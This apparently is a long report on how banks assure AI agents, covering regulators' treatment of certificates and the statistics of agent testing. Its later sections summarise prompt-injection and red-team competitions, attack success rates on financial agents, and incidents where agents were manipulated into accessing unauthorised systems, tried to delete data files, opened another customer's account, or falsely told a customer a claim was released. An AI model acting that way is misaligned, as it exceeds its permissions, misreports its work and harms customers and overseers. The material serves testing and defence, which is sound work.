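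The exclusion of agents probably matters less than it sounds. The agencies also say that failing to follow the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism, so including agents would not have forced any bank to validate them. Weak management of model risk can still lead to findings of unsafe or unsound practices, as the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor notes, and a bank that let an agent pay refunds without testing it would risk such a finding despite the exclusion. US regulators have been asking banks what limits they place on agents, how they monitor them and how they can shut them down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The main loss is that validators no longer have a shared US text to cite when a department insists that its agent doesn't need a full validation.

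The agencies promised in April to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. The request was still only planned in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and it does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. The FDIC has separately asked for comments on its examinations of banks' information technology. The FDIC's request mentions agentic AI among emerging technologies, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

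Meanwhile, the OCC filled part of the gap alone on 4 November by issuing *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners whose title is the US government's new name for AI. The framework creates no new requirements for banks. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it says that some principles of model risk management may be useful for these systems, with the scope, frequency and independence of the work adapted to how much harm the system could do and how fast it changes. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that validating a system only once may be insufficient when its outputs vary or a vendor can change it. For the refund agent, this would mean repeating at least some of the 600 test disputes after launch.

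### Kaufman Rossin's validation of Bretton AI

Vendors have begun to obtain validations themselves. Bretton AI sells agents that help financial firms check customers' identities, investigate possible money laundering and screen names against sanctions lists. Its clients include Robinhood, Mercury and Lead Bank. The Paypers reported that the accounting and advisory firm Kaufman Rossin completed an independent model validation of these agents.

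Kaufman Rossin examined much of what a bank's validators would want to know. Its review covered conceptual soundness, processing and outputs, including the models' accuracy and stability and whether someone can trace how an agent reached a decision. It also covered change management, monitoring and governance. This covers much more than a security report does, and a bank that could read the full findings might save weeks of work.

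The Paypers' article on the public announcement gives no accuracy figure, number of test cases, list of faults or software version. Kaufman Rossin compared Bretton's approach with industry practices and regulatory guidance, but the article doesn't identify the guidance, and April's interagency guidance excludes agents. The article also doesn't say who commissioned the work. Bretton probably paid for it, since the company announced it and its chief executive, Will Lawrence, presented it as scrutiny beyond the company's own evaluations.

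An accuracy figure alone would not have helped much. Suppose a bank receives 5,000 alerts a month about possible sanctions matches or money laundering, and 50 of them are serious. An agent that dismissed every alert would be right 99% of the time and would miss every serious case. The bank needs to know how many of the 50 the agent would dismiss. As with refunds, this is difficult to measure, because the bank may never find out that a customer it cleared was laundering money.

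Jason Chorlins, a principal at Kaufman Rossin, praised Bretton's combination of language models with fixed rules and mandatory human review before final decisions. Human review is a sensible safeguard, but an examination of the vendor can't show how carefully the bank's reviewers read. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the OCC's framework also raises the concern that high volumes of approvals may undermine human oversight.

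SR 26-2 allows outside parties to validate vendor products, and a bank could reasonably take the same approach with agents. It would first need Kaufman Rossin's full report, including the test cases and any limitations. Bretton says it bases its own evaluations on the policies of the institutions that use its agents, so the bank should also ask for the results under its own policy. The bank would then have to test the agents on its own customers and alerts. For example, it could mix 200 old alerts that its investigators found serious with 1,800 harmless ones and count how many of the 200 the agent dismisses.

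The bank should test its reviewers in the same exercise by giving them the agent's recommendations, including the wrong ones, without telling them which are wrong. If a bank has 50 serious alerts a month and the agent dismisses 4% of them, it will wrongly dismiss two. Reviewers who catch half of those mistakes will let one serious case through each month, while reviewers who approve everything will let both through.

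## What financial regulators require and how much weight they give certificates

A bank may use an outside certificate as evidence about a vendor, and some regulators list certificates among the things it should consider. But no regulator discussed here lets the bank treat a certificate as proof that an AI agent behaves properly in the bank's own installation. The regulators differ mainly in how precisely they specify what else the bank must do, and the European Union is the most precise.

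### The Financial Stability Board's sound practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published the final version of its 12 sound practices on 15 October 2026. Four cover the governance of the whole institution and eight cover the management of AI from selection to daily use, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). They are voluntary, and a bank can adapt them to its size and risks, but it still has reason to take them into account. In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expected the June draft to influence how national supervisors work.

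Sound Practice 12 in the Financial Stability Board's draft is about AI that a bank gets from outside vendors. The Board described banks that write rights of access, audit and information into their contracts, then use tools such as legal disclosures, model cards and certificates to learn more about the vendor's product. It treated an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as "a layer of independent validation" and mentioned external attestations as a way to fill gaps in a vendor's answers.

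The draft also allowed for pooled audits, in which several banks jointly appoint an auditor to examine a vendor they all use. If 20 banks split a $300,000 audit equally, each pays $15,000, and the vendor hosts one inspection instead of 20. A pooled audit suits the parts of the product that every bank shares, such as the vendor's servers and its procedure for releasing software. It is less useful for examining the refund agent's $500 limit or its connection to one bank's accounts, because the other 19 banks have no reason to pay for that work.

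The Board also found that the tools are generally not made for the financial sector and may miss its particular risks and legal duties. For example, EU payments law in most cases gives a bank until the end of the next business day to refund a payment that the customer didn't authorise. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could competently audit the vendor without knowing about this deadline. The Board suggested that banks, authorities and AI providers work together on versions for finance, and gave the example of a shared responsibility model from a UK forum of firms and authorities.

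A certificate about governance leaves the bank with a lot of work because, under Sound Practice 9 of the draft, a bank judging an agent's performance has to consider whether the agent's actions were appropriate as well as whether it achieved its objective. The agent that opened the account of another customer with the same name before issuing the correct refund achieved its objective, but that action was inappropriate. Banks may therefore have to monitor specific actions as well as results.

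The Board called the assessment of agents "a live area of research", so an examiner has no settled method to demand. It gave an example of a cautious start, in which a financial institution tests its agents on every task they are allowed to do and repeats the tests at different times to look for deviations. Staff also try to push the agents into forbidden actions, such as opening financial accounts. According to the draft, a bank should, where possible, decide which results are acceptable before it sees them, though this may be harder for agents.

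According to DIGIT, the final report describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate AI agents into trying to access unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

The final version also puts more responsibility on the bank than the draft did. According to CNA, the Board now says more intensive human oversight will be critical for higher-risk uses, and that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the guidance still includes testing and continuous monitoring in proportion to the risk. For the refund agent, a $500 threshold is one trigger. The bank might add another for a second refund to the same customer within 30 days, which would have sent the duplicate $300 payment to a member of staff. A certifier can't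 choose these triggers for the bank, because they depend on how much loss and delay the bank is willing to accept.

The practices don't specify how much evidence is enough. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) told the Board that the draft contained "the foundations of an assurance model" but needed examples of the evidence and decision records required for high-risk uses. AIUC has a commercial interest here, but it is right about the gap. Two banks could claim to follow Sound Practice 12, one after testing the agent for a month and the other after filing a certificate.

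### DORA and the limits on relying on certificates

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is much harder to satisfy with certificates alone. It has applied to banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial companies since 17 January 2025. It covers the security and reliability of their computer systems, including services they buy.

The strictest contract rules apply when a service supports a critical or important function. This is roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with financial law. The bank must decide for itself which functions qualify. Handling card disputes may well be one, since a faulty agent could miss the legal deadline for thousands of refunds.

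For such a service, the contract must give the bank, anyone it appoints and its supervisor unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the vendor. If an inspection would affect the vendor's other customers, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. Under a regulation that the European Commission adopted in 2024, banks can send their own auditors, join a pooled audit or, where appropriate, use certificates and audit reports that the vendor provides.

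That regulation contains the clearest warning about certificates in any of these rules. Over time, a bank must not rely on certificates and vendors' audit reports alone. It may use them at all only if it meets eight conditions, which are roughly as follows:

- The bank is satisfied with the vendor's audit plan.
- The document covers the systems and key controls that the bank has identified, and the relevant legal requirements.
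- The bank assesses the content thoroughly and continually, and checks that the document is not out of date.
- The bank makes sure that future versions will cover the key systems and controls too.
- The bank is satisfied that the certifier or auditor is capable of the work.
- The certifier or auditor worked to widely recognised professional standards and tested whether the key controls operated effectively.
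- The contract allows the bank to ask, reasonably often, for a wider scope.
- The bank keeps the right to carry out its own audits and pooled audits.

Suppose the refund agent's vendor offers an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a type 2 SOC 2 report. The second and sixth conditions will be hard to meet with the certificate because, unlike the SOC 2 report, it doesn't list the controls that the auditors checked.

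The bank still has to compare that list with its own. If it has identified "no more than one refund per charge" as a key control and the SOC 2 auditor never tested it, the bank cannot rely on the report for that control, even if the auditor's opinion is favourable. The bank can ask the vendor to have the auditor include the control next year. Meanwhile, it can test the control itself by submitting the same claim twice in a test account, which would take a few minutes.

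This makes the EU rule more sensible than accepting or rejecting certificates outright. A bank can rely on the SOC 2 report for staff access, which the auditor actually tested, and run its own tests on refunds. But the rule can fail if a busy purchasing department marks all eight conditions as met without reading past the auditor's opinion, and the supervisor would have to read the report to notice.

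DORA doesn't create a certificate for vendors, so "DORA certified" on a vendor's website is at best a private company's opinion. In November 2025, the European supervisory authorities named 19 technology companies as critical providers and placed them under direct oversight because much of the financial sector depends on them. This designation does not mean that the authorities have approved the companies' products.

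### Threat-led penetration tests

DORA also requires some financial firms to have threat-led penetration tests, in which testers attack the firm's live systems under controlled conditions. Supervisors choose the firms, mainly large or important ones, which must normally undergo a test at least every three years. Each test must cover several or all of the firm's critical or important functions and can include systems that a vendor runs.

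The test begins with research into who would want to attack this particular bank and how. Testers turn the research into attack scenarios and spend at least 12 weeks trying to carry them out. Only a small group at the bank knows about the test, so the staff who defend its systems respond as they would to a real intruder. Afterwards the testers and defenders review the attacks together, and the bank draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses.

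The authority then issues an attestation that the bank performed the test as the law requires, mainly so that authorities in other EU countries will accept the test and not ask for another. A bank can get this attestation even if the testers broke into everything they tried. Judging how well the bank did requires the findings and the repair plan, which the bank has good reason to keep confidential.

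This test is far tougher than anything an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate requires, but it may not reach the refund agent, because the testers are likely to target something more valuable than a $480 refund, such as control of the payment system. The Financial Stability Board wrote in its draft that authorities and firms might add AI scenarios to these tests after more work on the ethical, legal and practical implications. Three years is also a long time between tests, since an agent that handles 200,000 disputes a month would decide 7.2 million of them in that period.

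### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes AI systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with those that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It doesn't require an outside certificate for these systems. Instead, the company that develops the system, which the Act calls the provider, checks for itself that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider can be a vendor or a bank that built its own model.

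In this procedure, the provider first checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines the technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements on matters such as data, accuracy, records and human oversight. Finally, it checks that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system match the documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark.

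No outside assessor has to see any of this before the system goes on sale. The Act requires outside assessors (notified bodies) mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as certain medical devices. A CE mark on a credit-scoring system is therefore the vendor's own formal statement, not independent evidence. It still has some value, because authorities can demand the documentation and fine a provider for breaking the rules.

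An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself settle the first step, because the standard gives no presumption of conformity under the Act. This presumption means that if a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 was adopted as a European standard in March 2026, but that did not create the presumption, because adoption by a standards body and publication in the Official Journal are separate steps.

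It also makes sense to keep them separate because under ISO/IEC 42001 an organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, whereas the Act sets requirements for each high-risk system to protect people's health, safety and rights. The European standards bodies have been drafting another standard, prEN 18286, for the Act's quality management requirements. A vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has probably done some of the necessary work, but it still has to show that its scoring system complies with the Act.

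A bank that builds its own scoring model can meet most of the quality management requirements by following the internal governance rules that EU financial law already imposes on it. Before using a high-risk scoring system, whether built or bought, a bank must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. This includes considering who might wrongly lose access to credit and how those people could complain.

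These requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A scoring system already in use by 2 December 2027 is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Before that date, a vendor can prepare for the assessment, but a claim to have "passed" the Act's credit-scoring requirements is worth questioning.

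The refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, because it decides whether to return money, not whether to lend it. Fraud detection is also exempt from the credit-scoring category. The agent could become high-risk if the bank began using its notes to decide which customers get a credit card. The Act classifies systems by use rather than autonomy, so an agent that moves money without approval can face lighter requirements than a simple scoring model that only advises a loan officer.

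### Third-party guidance in the United States

US regulators treat certificates as part of a bank's research on a vendor and leave the bank to judge how much weight to give them. In June 2023, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on other companies. It applies to nearly every kind of business relationship. Because SR 26-2 excludes agents, an examiner reviewing a refund agent that a bank had bought would probably start with the 2023 guidance.

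The guidance covers a bank's relationship with a vendor from planning through research, contract negotiation and monitoring to termination. At the research stage, the agencies suggest that the bank consider any independent certification against recognised standards, such as ISO's. They also suggest reading the vendor's SOC reports and deciding whether they contain enough information to assess the risk and whether they cover the vendor's subcontractors, such as the supplier of the refund agent's underlying model. If they don't, the bank may need to audit the vendor itself or commission an audit.

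Under the guidance, a bank may still buy from a vendor that refuses to provide what the bank wants. The agencies advise the bank to record what is missing, assess the resulting risk and consider other ways to deal with it, including using another vendor. This is more flexible than DORA, which sets the bank's minimum contractual rights in law. It also leaves a small bank in a weak position with a large AI company, because the bank can't cite a binding rule when it asks for an audit clause.

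Guidance of this kind does not have the force of law, but banks are legally required to operate safely and obey consumer protection law whether their own staff or a vendor does the work. The Bank Service Company Act also lets US agencies examine some companies that provide services to banks. These examinations are for supervision, and vendors can't use them as certificates.

### The NIST and Treasury frameworks

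Vendors in the United States often mention the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023. It is voluntary and applies to any industry. It groups its advice under four functions:

- **Govern:** give people responsibility for AI risks and set policies.
- **Map:** work out what the system is for, where it will run and whom it could affect.
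- **Measure:** test the system and track its risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, and act on them.

Under "measure", NIST advises organisations to demonstrate a system's performance in conditions similar to those in which it will run. A vendor that tested the refund agent only on a demonstration account system would not meet this recommendation, however well the agent scored. NIST also recommends regular assessments involving independent assessors or internal experts who did not do the front-line development, which is close to what a bank's validators do.

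NIST does not certify anyone against its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). A consultant can compare a vendor with the framework and write a report, which may be good, but a vendor that calls itself "NIST AI RMF certified" is referring to a private certification scheme.

In February 2026, the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. According to Market Realist's *AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment*, it adapts NIST's framework to the operations and regulation of financial firms, and firms of different sizes and levels of experience with AI can use it. It also provides a common vocabulary for technical, legal and compliance staff. The framework partly provides the finance-specific tools that the Financial Stability Board found lacking, but it is a framework for managing risk and does not lead to an official certificate.

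In April, NIST began a critical-infrastructure version of its framework, which it plans to extend to human oversight and AI recommendations that people can trace and audit. It has also drafted TEVV-Athlon, a framework for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and took comments until 6 October. This draft is more relevant to the bank's problem because it concerns whether an AI system is fit for the environment where it will operate. A vendor cannot sensibly claim to conform to a draft, and nobody yet knows whether banks will adopt the final version.

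The Market Realist article centers on an engineer at Theom.ai, a security vendor, so it is not a neutral guide to these frameworks. Still, Theom's experience supports the advice to test under realistic conditions, because it shows that a control that passes a vendor's own tests can still fail at the scale of a large bank. When Theom installed its software at a large financial institution, database queries that had worked for smaller customers began to time out. The original software handled roughly 100,000 queries a day, and the redesigned version eventually had to handle more than 500 million.

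### Singapore and the United Kingdom

Ho Hern Shin, deputy managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), led the work on the Financial Stability Board's draft sound practices (FSB, 2026, press release). In November 2025, MAS proposed similar guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and agents as well as older models. A firm would keep an inventory of its AI, assess how much harm each use could do, and apply proportionate controls from development to retirement. MAS guidelines are not legally binding, but MAS considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk.

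Singapore also has a long-standing arrangement for sharing audits. The Association of Banks in Singapore publishes control guidelines for banks' service providers. An outside auditor checks a provider against these guidelines and writes a report that the provider can give to all its bank customers. The report is more useful to a bank than a general security certificate because the industry wrote the criteria for its own needs. Like a SOC 2 report, though, it covers only the provider's controls.

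For AI in particular, MAS has paid more attention to banks' own tests. Its December 2024 information paper on how banks manage AI models describes banks that run compensatory tests when a vendor discloses too little, and that update contracts to include audit rights and notice of new AI features.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, is about as direct as the EU. Its 2021 statement on outsourcing allows firms to use certificates, audit reports and pooled audits. For important services, the PRA expects firms to assess whether the information in these is adequate, and not to assume that a service meets their obligations just because it has a certificate.

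The PRA's 2023 statement on model risk, which applies to banks that use their own models to calculate capital, may also cover agents. The PRA's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so software that writes messages and makes decisions fits it more easily than it fits the US definition. Under the statement, these banks should validate a vendor's model to the same standards as their own and check how it performs in their own use. A vendor's validation report would help a bank's validators but could not replace their work.

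The FCA has called for continuous assurance of agents but has no separate rulebook for AI. It applies existing rules, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether customers get them. If the refund agent rejects valid claims from customers who write poor English, the bank has to notice and correct the problem. The vendor's certificate would be little defence, because the FCA would care about the rejected claims and how the bank responded to them.

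UK regulators can directly oversee critical third parties, the suppliers (including technology companies) whose failure could threaten the financial system. A supplier under this oversight may not suggest that regulators have therefore endorsed it.

The table compares the main instruments. A certificate from a private certifier may help a firm with any of them, but only the AI Act provides for a formal conformity assessment. For credit scoring, the provider does that assessment itself.

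| Instrument | Legal force | Object | Weight given to certificates | Can a vendor get an official certificate against it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSB sound practices | Voluntary | A financial institution's use of AI | One source of assurance about a provider's governance | No |
| DORA and its 2024 regulation on contracts | Binding EU law | Computer systems and bought-in services | Usable under eight conditions, never alone over time | No |
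| DORA threat-led penetration tests | Binding for selected firms | Live systems behind critical functions | A certificate cannot replace the test | No; the tested firm gets an attestation that it held the test properly |
| EU AI Act, credit scoring | Binding EU law, from 2 December 2027 | Each high-risk AI system | ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity by itself | No outside certificate required; the provider declares conformity |
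| US third-party guidance (2023) | Guidance without the force of law | A bank's relationship with a vendor | Something to consider, with SOC reports and possibly the bank's own audit | No |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | An organisation's AI risks, in any industry | Recommends independent assessment but requires no certificate | No |
| US Treasury's financial-sector framework | Voluntary | A financial institution's AI risks | No official certificate attached | No |
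| NIST's TEVV-Athlon | Draft | Testing of AI systems | None set | No |
| MAS guidelines on AI, proposed in November 2025 | Not binding, but MAS considers compliance | A financial institution's use of AI | Supporting evidence, alongside the firm's own tests | No |
| PRA statement on outsourcing | Supervisory expectations, backed by binding rules | Outsourced and other third-party services | Usable if the firm assesses the content; existence alone is not enough | No |
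| FCA Consumer Duty | Binding rules | Outcomes for retail customers | No special weight; the firm has to monitor outcomes | No |

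## What tests of an agent's behaviour can prove

Regulators leave the bank to check whether the refund agent behaves properly as the bank has installed it, and before launch the bank does this mostly by testing. One wrong payment in a test proves that the agent can fail, while a long run of correct payments is harder to interpret. The bank can still calculate how much such a run proves, at least if the test resembles the agent's actual work.

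### How an agent test works

Many tests of customer-service agents follow the design of *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems). The testers fill a database with fictional customers. They give the agent a policy to follow and tools, which are its only means of reading or changing the database. Another language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the correct final state and checks what the agent told the customer.

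One scenario for the refund agent could use the honest customer who had already received her $300. The testers set up her account with the refund paid, and the simulated customer asks whether the matter is closed. The agent passes if it tells her that it is and the account still shows one refund. As *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, comparing databases makes the success criterion unambiguous. But this method only works when the policy has one right answer, and not every dispute has one.

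The banking version, *τ-Knowledge* (2026), is harder because the agent has to find the rules itself in 698 documents. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that software grades 96 of the 97 tasks without a language model. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes a version in which the agent must also tell the customer every required fact, and a conversation that breaks off early scores zero.

A grader that read only the agent's final reply would miss many errors. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four recent AI models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks. In one attempt, the agent told a customer that the bank had released its claim on his truck, when the agent had only asked a colleague to release it.

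The final database can also be misleading, because it doesn't show whether the agent read a stranger's account before paying the right person. *HAS-Bench* (2026) therefore includes a measure that fails an agent for any unsafe action, even if it later corrects the result. In *FraudBench*, Pai and Xian (2026) have their grader read the whole conversation, because a request that is harmless by itself can be suspicious after something the caller admitted earlier. For example, a customer may normally move money between her own accounts, but not after telling the agent that the money belongs to somebody else.

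A grader that checks only totals can also miss errors. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, the agent had to divide $40,000 among three business partners. In 15 of the 32 attempts, it paid out exactly $40,000 but overpaid one partner by $165 and underpaid the other two.

Many tests use a language model to grade behaviour that other software can't judge. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026), the grader agreed with human reviewers on 89.1% of 92 decisions. Agreement was lowest on evasive wording, where the grader tended to miss violations.

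An agent can handle the same dispute correctly one time and wrongly the next, so testers need to run each case more than once. A common strict measure, pass^k, counts a task only if the agent solves it in all of k independent attempts. Rupawalla ran each task eight times. Of the 25 tasks with a simulated colleague, Grok 4.7 solved 22 at least once but none all eight times. GPT-6.1 Sol solved only 14 at least once, but it solved five of those every time. A vendor could demonstrate an impressive success with either model, but one success would be weak evidence that the agent will succeed again.

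Single runs can also mislead about refusals. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from a small open model with its most common answer over 20 runs. One run gave the wrong classification for about 7.5% of prompts, and three runs cut this to about 5%.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the testers run *n* independent disputes and the agent has the same unknown probability *p* of mishandling each one. The chance that it gets all of them right is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

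(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. AIUC advertises roughly 5,000 simulations for ElevenLabs. If 5,000 runs produced no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/5,000, or 0.06%. At the bank's volume, that would be 120 mishandled disputes a month.

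| Clean independent runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a month the bank can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 120 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 10 |
| 600,000 | 0.0005% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not a prediction of it, so an agent with 5,000 clean runs may make no mistakes at all. The 95% means that if the true rate were 0.06% or more, a test of 5,000 runs would come out clean at most 5% of the time. A bank that accepts 90% confidence needs fewer runs for the same bound. By the general formula in *CORE-RL* (2026), about 45 clean runs support a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence.

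Tests are therefore quite good at ruling out common failures and poor at ruling out rare ones, as Kaur argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). If the refund agent mishandled one dispute in 1,000, a test with 5,000 runs would have only a 0.7% chance of missing the problem. But if it mishandled one in 10,000, the same test would miss the problem 61% of the time, and the bank would then make about 20 bad decisions a month that its testers had never seen. Kaur works for a security company's research lab, but anyone can check this arithmetic.

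To support an expected rate below one failure a month, the bank would need about 600,000 clean runs, equal to three months of real disputes. If each simulated dispute cost 20 cents, the test would cost $120,000, which a large bank could afford, but writing that many different disputes would be much harder.

Real tests usually find some failures. If the agent fails 5 of the 5,000 runs, the observed rate is 0.1%, or 200 failures a month. The upper bound is the rate at which testers would see five or fewer failures only 5% of the time. This is about 0.21%, or 420 failures a month.

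If the vendor fixes the five faults and runs the same 5,000 disputes again without a failure, the bank shouldn't treat this as a clean result, because the vendor adjusted the agent to pass those cases. The bank needs to test the agent on new disputes that the vendor hasn't seen.

These figures also assume that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only 80% of wrong refunds, 5,000 runs with no detected failures support an upper bound of 0.075% on the failure rate instead of 0.06%, and the number of possible failures rises from 120 to 150.

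### Are the runs independent?

Testers often write a few hundred disputes and run each many times. Repeats show how consistent the agent is, but they add less information than new disputes do. Kaur uses a standard correction called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of runs per dispute, and *ρ* measures how strongly runs of the same dispute tend to have the same result, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). If the 5,000 runs consist of 200 disputes with 25 runs each, and *ρ* is 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 5,000 runs then provide as much information as about 1,470 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 0.2%, or roughly 400 failures a month.

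If the agent always handled the same dispute in the same way, the 5,000 runs would provide only as much evidence as 200, and the bank couldn't rule out 3,000 failures a month. Kaur warns that the correction is an approximation, but it is good enough to show why a bank should ask how many different disputes the testers used. Disputes that a language model wrote from one template are also likely to produce the same result, even if the names and amounts differ.

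### Do the test cases resemble real disputes?

The bound applies only to disputes like those in the test. Suppose all 5,000 test disputes are in fluent English, but a tenth of the bank's customers write poor English and the agent mishandles 1% of their disputes. The agent would make 200 mistakes a month, and adding more test cases in fluent English would not reveal them.

Kaur found a gap of this kind when she compared two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to AI chatbots. By her measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. These benchmarks contain deliberately harmful requests, so they should differ from ordinary use. The comparison doesn't show how closely they resemble real attacks.

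Simulated users are another weak point. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measured differences in behaviour between human and simulated users on 165 customer-service tasks, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. Rupawalla also had trouble with a simulated employee. In one attempt, an agent put a customer's money in the wrong place without asking for instructions, and the employee, who should have waited for the agent to ask, told it to leave the money there.

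The bank can reduce this problem by replaying closed disputes, as in a validation. If it draws 5,000 at random from last month's files, the sample will include poor English, missing receipts and angry customers in roughly the proportions the bank actually sees. The simulation still has to make up the customer's answer when the agent asks something the original clerk did not. After launch, staff can also check a random sample of live decisions, which involve no simulation. If they check 1,000 decisions in a month and all are correct, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.3%. Five such months would lower it to 0.06% if nobody had changed the agent in the meantime.

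### What happens when attackers keep trying

A fraudster doesn't draw disputes at random. Suppose one kind of attack works only once in 1,000 independent tries. The chance that it works at least once in 1,000 tries is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 63%

An agent that resists 99.9% of fraudulent attempts will probably still pay out at least once in 1,000 tries. Real fraudsters also improve their chances by keeping what nearly worked and changing the rest, so their attempts aren't independent. They can tell others what worked, too. But a bank can block a customer after three suspicious disputes, so a single fraudster would need hundreds of accounts to make 1,000 tries. Blocking suspicious accounts may well do more good than making the agent slightly harder to fool.

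The largest body of evidence on persistent attackers comes from public competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that ran for a month in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents break their rules. The agents used 22 AI models in 44 simulated settings, including finance and customer support. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. AI systems judged the attempts, and government experts were available for appeals.

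Attackers succeeded against every model. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but attackers usually made several attempts per session, and they succeeded in 12.7% of sessions. Those who talked to the agent succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, whereas those who hid instructions in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. The refund agent reads receipts and merchants' letters as well as customers' messages, so a bank that tests only conversations may miss the more effective attacks.

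The organisers then selected 4,700 of the strongest attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attempt, they could make most models break the rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours tested. With 10 to 100 attempts, they could do so for nearly all the behaviours. Because these attacks had already worked on at least one model, the results show what a fraudster with a good collection of attacks can do, rather than a beginner.

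*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a later competition that used only hidden instructions. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The choice of model makes a big difference, but even at 0.5%, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

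Red-team tests, in which assessors imitate such attackers, must be counted differently. If an expert sends the refund agent 100 messages and adapts each to the last reply, Kaur counts them as a single trial. A bank that applied the rule of three to all 100 messages would greatly overstate what it had learned.

One skilled campaign can still provide strong evidence. Suppose a red team would break a weak agent in 90% of campaigns and a robust one in 10%. If the team fails, the odds that the agent is robust rise ninefold (0.9/0.1). Kaur calculates that an agent would have to pass about 4,400 fixed prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that its failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. But if the red team would also break a robust agent in 85% of campaigns, its failure raises the odds only 1.5-fold (0.15/0.1).

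The bank can't know these percentages in advance, but it can get some idea of the first by giving the team a deliberately weakened copy of the agent. If the team can't break the weak copy, its failure to break the real one proves very little.

### Attacks on financial agents

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 31 simulated financial settings, including lending, insurance and payments. It defined 107 weaknesses based on real regulatory violations and tried eight kinds of attack on each, 856 in all. An attack counted as successful if the agent did something forbidden, such as approving a transaction it should have refused.

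The attacks' average success rate ranged from 6.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50% for Qwen3-Max. Counting a weakness as exploited if any of the eight attacks works raises the figures to 26% of weaknesses for Haiku and 86% for Qwen3-Max.

In Haiku's results, the successful attacks were evidently concentrated on certain weaknesses. If each of the eight attacks had independently had a 6.7% chance of working, at least one would have worked on about 43% of the weaknesses, but the actual figure was 26%. This concentration helps a bank that finds and fixes those weaknesses, but an average can conceal a weakness that nearly every attack exploits.

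The researchers also tested separate AI systems that screen incoming messages. The one that caught the most attacks stopped 61% of them but also flagged 30% of harmless requests. At that rate, it would delay about 60,000 of the bank's disputes a month. The 30% rate is based on only 107 harmless requests, but any rate close to that would make the filter impractical for refunds.

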